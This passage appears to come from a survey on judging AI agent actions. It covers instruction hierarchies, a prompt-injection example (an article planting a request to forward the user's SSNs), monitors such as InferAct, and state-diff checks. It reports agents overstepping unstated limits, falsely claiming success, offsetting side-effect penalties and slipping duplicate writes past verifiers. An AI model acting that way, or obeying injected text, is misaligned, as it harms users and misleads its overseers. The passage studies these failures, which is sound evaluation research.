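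### Whose instructions count

The shop, the customer and the company that trained the model can all give the agent instructions, and these can conflict. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how OpenAI wants its models to behave, ranks them by authority:

1. Root: fixed rules from OpenAI that nobody can override in a conversation.
2. System: rules from OpenAI that can vary between products or users.
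3. Developer: instructions from the company that builds the product, here the shop.
4. User: instructions from the person using it, here the customer.
5. Guideline: defaults that a user or developer can override, even implicitly.
6. No authority: tool outputs, quoted text and the model's own earlier messages.

To find the instructions in force, the model gathers all the candidate instructions and gives each one the authority of the message or section that contains it. It then drops any instruction that conflicts with a higher one, is replaced by a later message at the same level, or looks like a mistake. OpenAI adopted this order in September 2025, according to its *Model Release Notes*. None of the changes listed there for later updates, through August 2026, alters it.

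The customer can therefore cancel the receipt, because the later message has the same authority as the earlier one. But the customer cannot lift the shop's limit on refunds by insisting. Users can, however, override some of OpenAI's own rules. In an example from OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, a user's request for a roast generally overrides the model's default policy against abuse.

OpenAI wrote this procedure for a model that is deciding what to do next. A judge who uses it afterwards must also consider when each instruction was given. If the customer withdraws the request for a receipt after the agent has emailed it, sending the email was still correct. The judge should not assume that the agent followed the hierarchy, since OpenAI acknowledges that its production models do not yet fully do so.

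Tool outputs have no authority of their own because the person who wrote a web page is usually neither the shop nor the customer. An agent that obeyed every instruction on a page would obey anyone who could put text in front of it. Attackers exploit this weakness in an attack called prompt injection.

But a user can delegate authority to a text. If a user tells the agent to follow the steps on the company's wiki, those steps have authority, at least as long as they are the kind of steps the user expected. Delegation can also be implicit. When a user asks a coding agent to add a feature, OpenAI expects the agent to follow relevant instructions in the project's README file. A judge who ignored every tool output would wrongly flag following the README as unrequested behaviour.

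The sender's label on a message does not always show whether the sender intended every instruction in it. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user pastes in an article on productivity and asks for a summary to send to colleagues. The article ends with a request to search the user's email for "SSN" (social security number) and forward any matches to a stranger. This request is part of the user's message, but the user may not have read it, so the model should ask before acting on it. A signed record of instructions could prove who sent the message, but it could not prove that the sender had read all of it.

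### Gaps and conflicts

Suppose a user writes "email John" and the address book contains two Johns. Emailing either one follows the instruction literally. If nothing else in the record indicates which John the user meant, a judge can only guess whether the agent chose the right one, but can still conclude that it should have asked first. Often the record does help. If the user exchanged ten messages with one John that week and none with the other, the agent could have worked out the answer from the mailbox.

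*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, a 2026 study of when agents should ask for clarification, distinguishes gaps in instructions that make the task fail, gaps that lead to a valid but unintended result, and harmless gaps. Valid but unintended results, such as an email to the wrong John, are probably the hardest for a judge to catch, because the run looks complete and no tool reports an error.

Agents often act despite such gaps. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) covers vague instructions for deploying and running software, in 69 families of tasks modelled on documented incidents, security flaws and tool behaviour. Across five combinations of agent and model, the agents overstepped the user's intended limits far more often than they completed the task safely. They acted on the wrong thing mainly because the target was unclear. Cues about how much damage a mistake could do had surprisingly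 little effect on whether they acted.

Instructions can also conflict in ways that an order of authority does not resolve. Suppose the shop's policy promises every refund within 24 hours and also forbids refunds before the returned item arrives. If the parcel takes three days, the agent must break one of these rules, and both have the same authority. OpenAI tells its models to consider the overall purpose in such cases, and to default to inaction if two root-level rules conflict. Inaction makes sense for root-level rules, which are mostly prohibitions, but here it would break the 24-hour promise. If the policy's purpose doesn't settle the question, the judge should report the conflict instead of blaming the agent for whichever rule it broke.

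Limits that nobody stated are a bigger problem. Huang and colleagues wrote seven versions of each of 48 computer tasks. One version was complete, and in the others the goal, the context or the constraints were ambiguous or missing. They tested five models with four harnesses (the software that supplies a model with context and runs its tools) in 20,160 runs. They scored every run against the complete task, including rules left out of the agent's instructions. The figures are percentages of runs.

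| Version of the task | Requirements met | Prohibitions respected | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0 | 98.7 | 76.5 |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9 | 94.3 | 25.0 |
| Goal missing | 13.8 | 92.5 | 12.5 |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4 | 91.7 | 27.8 |
| Context missing | 21.0 | 91.9 | 19.4 |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3 | 46.6 | 33.7 |
| Constraints missing | 77.5 | 4.7 | 0.0 |

When the goal was missing, the work was usually not done, which a judge can notice. When the constraints were missing, the agents finished as many tasks as with complete instructions, but every finished run broke a rule. A judge with only the instructions the agent received would probably have approved most of these runs. The 4.7% is not an estimate for ordinary work, because Huang and colleagues deliberately supplied tools that reached protected information or went beyond the task's limits.

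### Do agents notice that something is missing?

The agents in *AM-Bench* never received answers to their questions, so many runs that stopped to ask count as incomplete. Huang and colleagues estimated how often agents would have succeeded if every agent that asked had received the complete instructions. They replaced the result of each such run with the average result of the same model and harness on the complete version of the task. When the goal was missing, this raised the success rate from 12.5% to an estimated 36.6%, which implies that agents asked a question in at least 24% of those runs. A good part of the undone work was therefore due to agents waiting for an answer, which may have been the right thing to do.

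When the constraints are missing, success rises only from 0% to 3.2% by the same calculation, because the agents rarely asked. Unlike an agent without a goal, which doesn't know what to produce, an agent that hasn't been told about a prohibition has no obvious reason to think anything is missing.

In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested whether coding agents can tell a vague request from a complete one. They took 500 software issues that human annotators had judged sufficiently specified and had GPT-4o rewrite each one with much of the detail removed. The agents received either the original or the vague version, with one of three prompts that encouraged questions to different degrees. The table shows the results for the mildest prompt, under which the agent could ask if anything was unclear, and the strongest, under which questions were critical to success.

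| Model | Vague issues where it failed to ask (mild / strong) | Complete issues where it asked needlessly (mild / strong) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% / 18% | 8% / 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 81% / 10% | 0% / 36% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 100% / 100% | 0% / 0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57% / 6% | 46% / 93% |

Only the two Sonnet models ever reached an accuracy above 80%. Llama 3.1 70B with the strong prompt asked about nearly everything, and Qwen 3 Coder never asked. When the agents had to ask, the answers raised the share of vague issues they solved by up to 74% relative to working without answers. The Claude Sonnet models explored the code first and asked only about what they couldn't find there, so they got about as much information as Qwen 3 Coder with fewer questions.

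Later models still differ a lot in how often they ask questions. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* reports that, in 100 sessions per model on underspecified office tasks, GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. In the sessions with questions, the first came, on average, 43% of the way through for GPT-5.2 and 50% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. By then an agent may already have acted on a guess, so a judge should check whether the question came before the actions that depended on the answer.

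The content of an agent's question matters too. *LHAW* (2026), a benchmark that removes information from long tasks, used a judge model to flag agents that asked for too much or too little clarification. It flagged GPT-5.2 for asking for more than it needed in 38% of the trials where it asked something, and the Gemini models for asking for too little in 31% of theirs. Across all models, the rate of asking for too little was 26% overall and 48% in trials where the task failed.

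A judge needs a rule for when information counts as missing in order to penalise both failing to ask for it and asking needless questions. Vijayvargiya and colleagues use the sensible rule that a request is underspecified if the missing information would prevent an expert from producing a successful solution.

### The literal and the intended instruction

If a user writes "clean up my desktop" and the agent deletes every file on it, the agent has arguably followed the instruction literally. OpenAI uses this example to illustrate a misunderstood task. A judge has to decide whether to hold agents to the wording of an instruction or to what the user meant.

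The reasons for judging an agent against the wording of its instructions are mainly practical. The wording is on record, a program can often check actions against it, and two judges are more likely to agree on it than on someone's intentions. It also seems unfair to blame an agent for breaking a rule that nobody told it about. Safety is another argument, because an agent that may act on its own theory of what the user wants can justify almost anything.

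The argument for judging an action against the user's intention is that the user cares about the intention. People leave out things that seem obvious to them, and sometimes they make mistakes, such as forgetting the word "not". A judge who sticks to the wording will approve the deletion of the files and most of the *AM-Bench* runs that broke an unstated rule.

Fang, Zhu and Gurevych (2024), in *Preemptive Detection and Correction of Misaligned Actions in LLM Agents*, compare goals instead of matching individual words. Their detector, InferAct, steps in just before an agent takes a critical action, such as clicking "Buy Now". It works as follows:

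1. A language model looks at the agent's actions and their results so far, and infers what task $T'$ the agent seems to be carrying out.
2. The model decides whether completing $T'$ would also fulfil the user's actual task $T^*$. If so, the action goes ahead.
3. If not, and the action could be an intermediate step, the model decides whether $T'$ is at least progress towards $T^*$.
4. If the action fails these checks, InferAct alerts the user, who makes the final decision.

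In one case, the user wanted 66 by 66 inch blackout shades, and the agent was about to buy custom-sized ones. InferAct caught the mismatch, which the other methods in the comparison missed.

Fang and colleagues tested InferAct on web shopping, question answering and simulated household tasks, with three language models as detectors. InferAct had the highest macro-F1 score in eight of the nine combinations of task and model. Macro-F1 averages how well a detector identifies misaligned actions and how well it identifies correct ones, with a maximum of 1. With Llama-3-70B, InferAct scored 0.62 on shopping, compared with 0.49 for the best alternative, and 0.83 on household tasks, compared with 0.77.

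The alerts also helped the agent correct itself. After three rounds of written feedback, its success rate on shopping tasks rose from 30.0% to 47.7%. Checking every task without a detector raised it to 57.0%, but InferAct needed checks on at most half of the tasks. GPT-4 Turbo acted as the user and had access to the right answers. Real users would probably give less accurate feedback.

InferAct does not address how to interpret an unclear instruction, because Fang and colleagues assumed that the user's task was clear. The check in step 2 also tests only whether the action fulfils the request, not whether it goes beyond it. Buying a grey vanity bench with metal legs fulfils a request for "a vanity bench", and the extra detail does no harm. But cancelling a whole order also fulfils a request to cancel one item in it. Taken strictly, this would pass the check, so a judge needs a separate check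 for actions that go too far.

A judge can also read too much into an instruction. In one household task, an agent was told to heat an apple and put it in the fridge. It did so correctly, but GPT-4 Turbo, acting as the judge, flagged that the apple might need slicing first. The benchmark counted this as a false alarm, although a real cook might have found the question useful.

OpenAI's position lies between the two standards. It wants its models to consider the intent behind an instruction, but not to pursue goals that the instructions neither state nor logically require. If a user describes a conflict with a colleague, the model may suggest what to write, but must not send the colleague a message. Roughly, the user's presumed intention can rule out an action that the wording allows, such as deleting every file, but it rarely authorises an action that the wording doesn't allow. This seems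 a reasonable default for judges too, because wrongly holding an agent back usually does less damage than wrongly letting it act.

The choice between wording and intention matters less if the user and the agent agree on the limits beforehand. OpenAI recommends recording them in a structured form, with fields for the permitted tools, the maximum cost and the latest time the agent may act. If a user sets a maximum cost of $200, a program can check every purchase against it. The record also has a free-text field for other details, where the judge still has to interpret what the user meant.

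## What does the state before and after the action add?

A judge can learn from the instructions what the agent was supposed to do. To determine whether the action was appropriate in the circumstances and what it changed, the judge also needs the state of the systems the agent acted on, from before and after the action.

The state before an action shows whether its preconditions held. These are the things that must be true for the action to be possible or appropriate. Researchers in AI planning, the study of how programs choose sequences of actions, describe an action by its name, preconditions and effects. Muñoz-Avila, Dannenhauer and Reifsnyder (2019), in *Is Everything Going According to Plan?*, use a standard rule to predict the state after an action $a$:

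$$s' = (s \setminus \text{del}(a)) \cup \text{add}(a)$$

Here $s$ is the set of facts that hold before the action, $\text{del}(a)$ is the set of facts the action makes false, and $\text{add}(a)$ is the set it makes true. The formula only predicts the action's effect. To see what the action actually did, a judge compares the states recorded before and after it, which gives the state difference.

The shop's precondition for any refund is that the customer hasn't already got the money back. The table shows the row for order 4417 just before and just after the agent's refund call in two cases. In the first case the agent's refund is the only one, and in the second a colleague had already refunded the order that morning.

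| Field | First refund: before | First refund: after | Duplicate: before | Duplicate: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Cancelled | Cancelled | Cancelled | Cancelled |
| Paid | $120 | $120 | $120 | $120 |
| Refunded so far | $0 | $120 | $120 | $240 |

The refunded total rises by $120 in both cases, so the state difference is the same. The "before" columns show that the precondition held for the first refund but not for the duplicate.

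The final total of $240 also reveals the duplicate, but only because this shop keeps a running total. If the row instead had a single field set to "none" or "refunded", the duplicate would overwrite "refunded" with "refunded". The final row would be the same with or without the duplicate, and the state difference would be empty, although another $120 had left the shop's account. The judge would need the state before the action to find the error.

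Tools check some preconditions themselves. In τ-bench, a payment method that isn't in the customer's profile produces an error. But the flight-booking tool relies on the agent to enter how many bags the customer must pay for, although the policy's baggage allowance varies by customer. So a success code shows at most that the preconditions built into the tool held.

### Computing a state difference

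*No Task Fails Every Time* (2026), which measures the damage agents do, describes how to compare two copies of a database. A program first drops columns that vary between runs for irrelevant reasons, such as timestamps. It then matches rows by their primary key, the unique identifier of each row, and lists those added, removed or modified. Any change that the task's author didn't declare legitimate counts as damage, so the comparison also catches damage nobody foresaw.

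Whoever writes the rules for allowed changes has to consider that an allowed change can stop a rule from matching. For example, a rule might allow changes to orders whose status is "pending". Once the agent legitimately changes the status to "cancelled", the rule no longer matches the order, and the checking program reports damage that never happened.

A state difference can also reveal changes that don't appear in any tool call. In a test from *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026), a database command imports 200 customers. A hidden trigger, a rule inside the database that runs automatically, also updates an unrelated table. The command is the same with or without the trigger, so the action log would look the same either way. The paper's method runs the command provisionally, compares the changed rows with the approved result, and undoes everything if they differ. It compares values as well as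 the number of rows, because two imports of 200 customers might differ only in one customer's name.

### Comparing the final state with an expected one

Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, score each run by multiplying the results of the benchmark's two checks, one on the final database and one on the required strings in the agent's messages:

$$r = r_{\text{action}} \times r_{\text{output}}$$

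Each check returns 0 or 1, and a run has to pass both. In one task, a customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange two other items. If she can't do both, she wants the option that saves more money, and she wants to know how much each would save. The run succeeds if the agent's only change to the database is to return the bottle and its messages include "54.04" and "41.64".

The agent can look things up in any order and phrase its messages as it likes. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026), which uses the same method, notes that many different runs count as correct if they reach the target state. The check compares the whole database, so an extra refund fails the run if the database records it.

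The method requires every task to have exactly one right outcome. If the simulated customer's instructions didn't specify a payment method, for instance, two correct runs could end with different databases. Yao and colleagues removed such ambiguities by hand and ran each retail task more than 40 times to look for any that remained. Real customers' requests don't go through this preparation, so they can have more than one right outcome. The comparison can also misjudge a run if the expected database is wrong.

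AppWorld tests agents on everyday apps, such as those for payments and music. According to *When Interfaces Speak* (2026), it has 750 tasks, and unit tests score agents by checking the state for task completion and unintended changes. The two checks correspond to a specification's postcondition (what must be true at the end) and frame condition (what must stay the same).

Abrich (2026), in *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers*, found a gap in how AppWorld tests the frame condition. In one task, the agent must send payment requests to coworkers who haven't paid their share of a work dinner. A correct run sends three requests. Abrich repeated the last one, so one coworker received two, and the run still passed. This case is very close to the double refund. The tests check which tables changed, whether the agent edited or deleted existing requests, and whether each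 new request matches an expected share. But they match requests by recipient, so they treated the duplicate as the same request.

Repeating the last write caused an extra change in 5 of the 16 task templates that Abrich audited. The original tests rejected the duplicate in three of these templates and accepted it in two. Adding one test per template to count new records caught all the duplicates without rejecting a correct run. The original tests were much better at catching missing or wrong work, rejecting all 168 runs in which Abrich had planted it.

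Abrich chose what to plant after reading the tests' code, so these results don't show how often real agents' mistakes get past the tests. Agents do repeat writes, though. In AppWorld's published runs from 2024, 29 of the 249 runs that created a payment request made the same request twice. All 29 failed the tests, mostly for reasons other than the repeated request.

A record of the state has to survive until the judge reads it. The same audit covered WorkArena, a benchmark for office software, which does check for changes to the wrong fields. A script in the web page sets a flag when the agent edits a field outside the task, but submitting the form loads a new page, which usually erases the flag. When the test ran only once, after submission, it passed all 36 valid runs in which Abrich had filled in an extra field.

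### Changes the agent did not cause

A state difference lists what changed between two moments, regardless of who changed it. In τ-bench, only the agent's tool calls can change the database, so every change comes from the agent. But in a real shop, a colleague may edit an order or the warehouse may ship a parcel while the agent is working. To decide which changes are side effects of the agent's actions, a judge has to choose a baseline state to compare the result with.

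Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, studied this choice for agents that learn from rewards. They subtract a penalty for side effects from the reward for the task:

$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta \cdot d(s_{t+1};\, s'_{t+1})$$

Here $s'_{t+1}$ is the baseline state, $d$ measures how far the actual state deviates from it, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty. Two obvious baselines are the starting state and the inaction baseline, which is the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing.

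The starting-state and inaction baselines give different penalties in a simulated sushi restaurant. A dish moves along a conveyor belt towards a hungry person, who eats it when it reaches the end. The agent only has to walk to a goal square. The starting-state baseline treats the missing sushi as an irreversible change, so it penalises the agent for letting the person eat. Agents trained with this baseline took the dish off the belt. The inaction baseline gives no penalty, because the person would have eaten the sushi anyway.

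A judge that compares an agent's result with the starting state can make the same mistake and blame the agent for the parcel that the warehouse shipped. Comparing the result with the inaction baseline avoids this, but that state never occurred, so nobody can record it. The judge has to reconstruct it, for example by taking the earlier copy of the database and applying only the changes that other people made.

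"Doing nothing" also has more than one meaning. Krakovna and colleagues use it to mean that the agent is present but takes no action, while in earlier work they cite, it means that nobody ever switched the agent on. Order 4417 would have stayed active if the shop's agent had sat idle, but a human colleague would probably have cancelled it if the shop had never deployed an agent.

The inaction baseline can encourage a behaviour called offsetting. In another simulation, the agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls and breaks. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so the intact vase counts as a deviation from the baseline. Agents learned to rescue the vase, collect the reward and then put the vase back on the belt.

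Krakovna and colleagues prefer a stepwise baseline, which is the state that would have resulted if the agent had skipped only its latest action. Each change then counts once, when the agent makes it, so the agent has no reason to undo a rescue later. But comparing states right after each action misses delayed effects. If an agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still intact at first, and by the time it breaks, the baseline also includes the broken vase. Krakovna and colleagues therefore simulate the future from both states, with and without the action, and compare what happens. The shop has the same problem if the agent schedules a refund for the next day, because comparing the states right afterwards won't show a payment.

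### What a correct final state can hide

An agent can reach the right state in a forbidden way, such as by booking a flight before the customer agrees, and Yao and colleagues acknowledge that their checks can miss this. When Cao and colleagues stopped counting successes that involved violations, the share of τ-bench tasks that a model solved in all four attempts fell from 18–58% to 2–24%, depending on the model and domain. ToolSandbox, another benchmark with simulated users, addresses part of this problem by also checking for intermediate milestones and forbidden events.

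Comparing final states also misses changes that the agent later reversed. Suppose the shop's agent cancels order 4471 by mistake, then notices and restores it. The database is correct again, but the customer may already have received a cancellation email.

Such an email is an effect outside the database, and so is anything the agent tells the customer. τ-bench's string check covers only a small part of these effects, since a message can contain "54.04" and still misstate the refund policy.

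In *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026) studied agents that work for different people or organisations and exchange messages. They assessed what the environment recorded, whether the final product was correct, and how each agent behaved towards the others. An agent can also leak confidential data in a message while delivering a correct product. A gap in the environment's records can cause the opposite error, making an honest claim look like a fabrication.

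Treating the outbox as part of the state can bring some of these effects into the comparison. *No Task Fails Every Time* does something like this and puts external email in its most severe class of damage, along with deleted records. But a list of sent emails shows only that the agent sent something, not whether the contents were true or confidential.

### False success

A false success occurs when an agent reports that a task is done but the state shows it is not. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) measured how common these reports are among failed runs.

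On AppWorld, agents can end a run by writing "success" or "fail" to a database, so Advani could compare this status with the benchmark's evaluation. Agents reported success in 1,425 (75.8%) of the 1,879 failed runs that had a status. This figure excludes runs that ended without a status, and it excludes two of the four agent designs because they reported success whenever they finished. The models were fairly old, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.

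The runs from τ²-bench used more recent models. In these runs, Advani searched the agent's last message for phrases claiming completion, such as "has been processed", and phrases admitting failure. Human labels agreed with this method in 91.5% of 200 cases. False successes made up 45–48% of failures on the airline and retail tasks but only 3% on the telecom tasks. Across models, the rate ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. In its written reasoning, Qwen3-Max-Thinking tended to explain why the action should have worked instead of checking whether it had.

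The telecom figure may be low because the simulated user in that domain can check the state independently. Advani treats this as a hypothesis, since telecom is the only such domain and may differ from the others in other ways. The τ²-bench labels also cover more than invented actions. An agent that refunds the wrong order and then announces a refund counts as a false success, even though it did issue a refund.

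In the typical false success on AppWorld, the agent read a lot of data, changed little or nothing, and then reported success. Comparing the state before and after would expose many of these runs, because an empty difference contradicts any claim to have changed something. Without the state, the agent's claim can mislead a judge. Advani tested five language-model judges on τ²-bench. None had a ROC-AUC above 0.65, and they tended to take confident closing messages as evidence that the task was complete.

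### Measuring before claiming

Agents can use the state after an action to check their own work. *Done Is Not Correct* (Rodrigues, Rodrigues and Reddy G, 2026) tested this with agents that write code for mechanical parts in computer-aided design (CAD). The parts are a good test case because software can measure them exactly. The 13 tasks have 122 checks of properties such as hole positions, dimensions and volume. A silent failure is a valid part that the agent declares done but that fails at least one check.

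Rodrigues and colleagues ran four models three times on each task, for 156 attempts per condition. In the first condition, the agent wrote the code once and received no measurements. In the second, the software ran the code and returned the part's measurements, but not the target values or a verdict. If the agent changed the code and declared the part done in the same message, the software didn't accept the claim until the agent had seen the new measurements.

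| | No measurements | Measure before claiming |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts declared done | 98% | 81% |
| Silent failures | 22 of 156 | 5 of 156 |
| Share of "done" claims that were correct | 64% | 96% |
| Parts that passed every check | 64% | 78% |

A further test separated the effect of the measurements from that of the rule about claims. Agents received the same measurements but could declare a part done before seeing the measurements for their final code. There were 14 silent failures, and only 68% of claims were correct, so most of the benefit seems to come from the rule. The difference between 14 and 5 silent failures could be chance (p = 0.056), but the difference in correct claims is much too large to be chance.

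Measurements help only if the agent acts on them. One agent made a 30 mm long bushing whose bore should have run all the way through but stopped at 15 mm. The agent noted in its final message that the bore was half the required length, but still declared the part done.

The checks also catch only errors in the properties that somebody decided to measure. When Rodrigues and colleagues made their checks stricter, 18 of 519 verdicts changed from pass to fail. The stricter checks exposed errors such as holes that went only 5 mm into an 8 mm plate. The instructions for another task, an L-shaped bracket, allowed two readings of its depth, so some apparent failures may have been correct parts. Excluding this task reduces the silent failures from 16 to 2 of 144 attempts.

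### What should an agent expect to observe?

An agent that checks the state after acting needs to know what to expect. Muñoz-Avila and colleagues distinguish six kinds of expectations, which they collected from research on agents that plan and can revise their own goals.

| Expectation | What the agent checks |
|---|---|
| Immediate | The last action had its effects, and the next action's preconditions hold |
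| State | The whole observed state matches the predicted one |
| Informed | The combined effects of all its actions so far still hold |
| Goal regression | Everything that the remaining steps and the goal depend on holds |
| Goldilocks | The same, but with the plan's combined effects in place of a goal, for cases where the goal isn't known |
| Metacognitive | Its own reasoning works as it should, for example by producing an explanation when something unexpected happens |

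Immediate expectations are the easiest to check, but they can miss later changes. Suppose an agent has to turn on several beacons, and an opponent turns one off after the agent has moved on. The last action worked and the next one is possible, so the agent notices nothing. It would detect the problem if it checked either state or informed expectations.

State expectations have the opposite weakness, because changes that don't affect the plan can violate them. If a vehicle detects unexpected mud far from its route, the observed state no longer matches the prediction, even though the plan still works. Informed expectations exclude the mud because it has nothing to do with the vehicle's actions. In a busy shop, almost every new order from another customer would violate a state expectation.

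Goal regression works backwards from the goal. If $\text{reg}_i$ is what must be true after action $a_i$, then what must be true before it is

$$\text{reg}_{i-1} = (\text{reg}_i \setminus \text{add}(a_i)) \cup \text{pre}(a_i)$$

In goal regression, the agent works backward from the goal. For each action, it removes the conditions the action will bring about and adds the action's preconditions. This gives the smallest set of conditions that guarantees the rest of the plan will work. Four kinds of expectations (state, informed, goal regression and Goldilocks) guarantee that the agent has reached its goal when it stops. Of these, goal regression requires the least checking and state expectations the most.

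These guarantees require a correct description of each action's preconditions and effects, and goal regression also requires a complete plan. Language model agents often have neither. They can still use informed expectations informally, for example by checking, before sending the final message, that the order is still cancelled and the refund is still there.

### When the agent has the wrong picture of the state

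An agent may lose track of something it once knew. *Dude, Where's My State?* (Mehrotra, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent that edited a file after seeing a shortened view of it. The view omitted a line that the correct fix would have changed, and the next test failed.

Mehrotra and colleagues tested whether missing information causes such errors by giving four models tasks that required them to store values and recall them later, while limiting how many values remained available. When a required value was missing, the models were right 11.3% of the time. Restoring the value raised accuracy to 100%. Adding an irrelevant value of the same length instead lowered accuracy to 0%, so the improvement didn't come from the extra text.

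How much an agent must remember depends on what it still has to do. If its possible histories fall into $N$ groups that require different future answers, it needs at least $\log_2 N$ bits about the past. With less, two histories that require different answers can look identical to it, as they can to a judge who sees only the log.

One missing value can also make many later steps wrong. In a run of 64 additions, the agent made 19 errors because an input was missing and another 26 because it correctly added numbers that were already wrong. A judge who looked at those 26 steps in isolation would find no arithmetic mistakes.

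An agent's history can also misrepresent the state. In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) studied planning tasks in which an agent had entered a wrong value. They paused 319 runs after the error, edited the history but left the wrong value in the state, and had another model continue. With the original history, the model got 50% of the next few entries right. Adding a note that pointed out the mistake and gave the correct value raised this to 66%, compared with 51% for a note without useful content. Rewriting the history as if the agent had entered the correct value lowered it to 44%, even though the rewritten history also showed the correct value.

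In a second experiment, on AppWorld, Pakhomov and colleagues varied whether a database write took effect and whether the tool reported success. The table shows how often two models then completed the whole task.

| Tool's reply | Write absent | Write present |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 28% | 49% |
| Failure | 45% | 38% |

The models did better when the reply matched the state. The match may not explain all of the effect, because only the failure message stated explicitly that no data had changed.

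The researchers created these mismatches deliberately. All 72 successful writes they checked in the original AppWorld runs had taken effect. But even a truthful reply doesn't show that the state is correct. In 393 of the 1,074 planning runs that an agent had declared done, the state contained a wrong value that the tool had accurately confirmed as entered.

A false failure message can lead an agent to duplicate a write. In tasks where the original write had added a row to the database, Claude Sonnet 5 added the row again in 51% of runs after a false failure message, compared with 4% after a true success message. The second write was reasonable given the tool's report, but its precondition did not hold because the row was already in the database.

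## Which facts count, those that were true or those the agent could know?

An agent's action can be judged against the facts or against the evidence available to the agent when it acted. The two standards usually agree, because good evidence usually points to the truth, but they differ when the evidence is false, outdated or incomplete. For example, if an agent repeats a write because of a false failure message, the duplicate row is an error judged by the facts, but repeating the write was reasonable given the evidence.

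The outdated record for order 4417 shows that the customer paid $120, but the true amount is $102. An action can therefore be correct according to the record but wrong according to the true amount, or the reverse.

| What the agent does | By the facts | By the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Refunds $120, the amount in the record | Wrong | Correct |
| Means to refund $120 but types $102 by mistake | Correct | Wrong |

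### Jill's three drugs

Philosophers disagree about whether what a person ought to do depends on the facts or on the person's own perspective. Kiesewetter (2011), in *"Ought" and the Perspective of the Agent*, calls the two sides objectivists and perspectivists. The best-known argument against objectivism is an example Frank Jackson published in 1991.

Jill is a doctor whose patient, John, has a minor skin complaint. Drug A will very probably relieve it but not cure it completely. Of drugs B and C, one is a complete cure and the other will kill John, and Jill cannot tell which is which. By the facts, Jill ought to give whichever drug is the cure. By the evidence, she ought to give A. Suppose we value a complete cure at 10, relief at 8 and John's death at −1,000. The expected value of giving B, or of giving C, is

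$$0.5 \times 10 + 0.5 \times (-1000) = -495$$

and the expected value of giving A is close to 8.

Jill knows that A is not the best drug by the facts, so to try to do what the facts require, she would have to gamble with John's life. An agent that has seen only the $120 record can instead act on its best guess. It would be in Jill's position if it had two records, one showing $120 and the other $102, and no way to tell which was right. Asking a colleague would then be like giving drug A. It is probably the best action on the evidence, but not by the facts, because a fully informed agent would refund the right amount at once.

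Objectivists often reply that what Jill ought to do is a separate question from what we should blame her for. On this view she ought to give the cure, but it would be unreasonable not to give A. Kiesewetter objects that this leaves Jill with no guidance about what to do. The objection is weaker for a judge reviewing a finished run, because the judge doesn't have to choose an action and can report both verdicts.

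Perspectivists have trouble explaining advice. If a colleague knows that C is the cure, it is natural for the colleague to tell Jill "you ought to give C", although her own evidence favours A. A monitor can be in the colleague's position. If it can see the payment provider's records and the agent can't, it should stop the $120 refund even though the agent has done nothing unreasonable. Once the agent learns why it was stopped, its evidence changes, and under both standards it should refund $102.

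### What counts as available evidence

The philosopher Derek Parfit distinguished four senses of "wrong", according to The Philosophers' Magazine's *Not Knowing Everything That Matters*. An act can be wrong relative to the facts, the available evidence, the person's beliefs about the facts, or the person's own moral beliefs. Beliefs make a poor standard for agents because, as Kiesewetter points out, a person could escape an obligation by refusing to believe an inconvenient truth. An agent that read "$102" in the payment provider's record and ignored it would pass a test based on beliefs.

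A judge who goes by the evidence still has to decide which facts were available. Kiesewetter counts, roughly, the facts that people would take into account if they used their rational abilities properly. For an agent, these should include some facts it never looked up, because otherwise it could get better verdicts by looking up less. If the shop's agent has a tool for checking payments and its instructions say to use it before every refund, then the $102 figure was available, and refunding $120 was wrong by both standards. But the judge can't demand every possible check, because checking each order in several systems could cost the shop more than the occasional overpayment.

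An action can also fit the evidence and still be wrong. In *Decision-Theoretic Consequentialism and the Desire-Luck Problem*, Heydari Fard (2018) imagines that someone in a room has stolen Jill's watch, and that Jill suspects one person because of crime statistics about that person's race. Heydari Fard argues that Jill is blameworthy even if her inference is rational in the narrow sense of decision theory. A shop would face the same objection if its agent refused refunds to customers from certain postcodes because fraud was more common there.

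### Repairing, retraining and stopping

The facts are the right standard for repairing harm. The customer has $18 too much even if the agent acted reasonably, and the shop needs to know that to correct its accounts. If the customer had too little instead, the shop would owe them money whether or not anybody was at fault.

For blame and retraining, the evidence available to the agent is usually the better standard. Jackson writes, in a passage Heydari Fard quotes, that "we must perforce use what is available to us at the time". Punishing an agent for a sound decision that turned out badly can teach it to make worse decisions.

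People tend to judge decisions by their outcomes, and an outcome seems more predictable once they know it. *Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) tested whether the lessons agents write for themselves carry a similar bias into later runs. Each of 256 invented tasks had two tools, one that had succeeded in 80–93% of past runs and another in 50–70%. In a scripted run, an agent chose one of the tools and was assigned a success or a failure. A model wrote a lesson from this run. A fresh session of the same model then read the lesson and the full log of past runs, and chose a tool for the next run.

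Models that had read a lesson from a chance failure of the better tool chose the worse tool 11.6% of the time, compared with 0.4% when they had read an irrelevant note instead. These rates are averages over 11 models, and the effect was small or absent in the five from Anthropic and OpenAI. Lessons from a lucky success of the worse tool had almost no such effect.

Asking the model to judge the decision by what was known beforehand lowered the 11.6% to 7.5%. Giving it the same instruction after successes and failures, and letting it recommend no change, lowered the figure to 3.1%.

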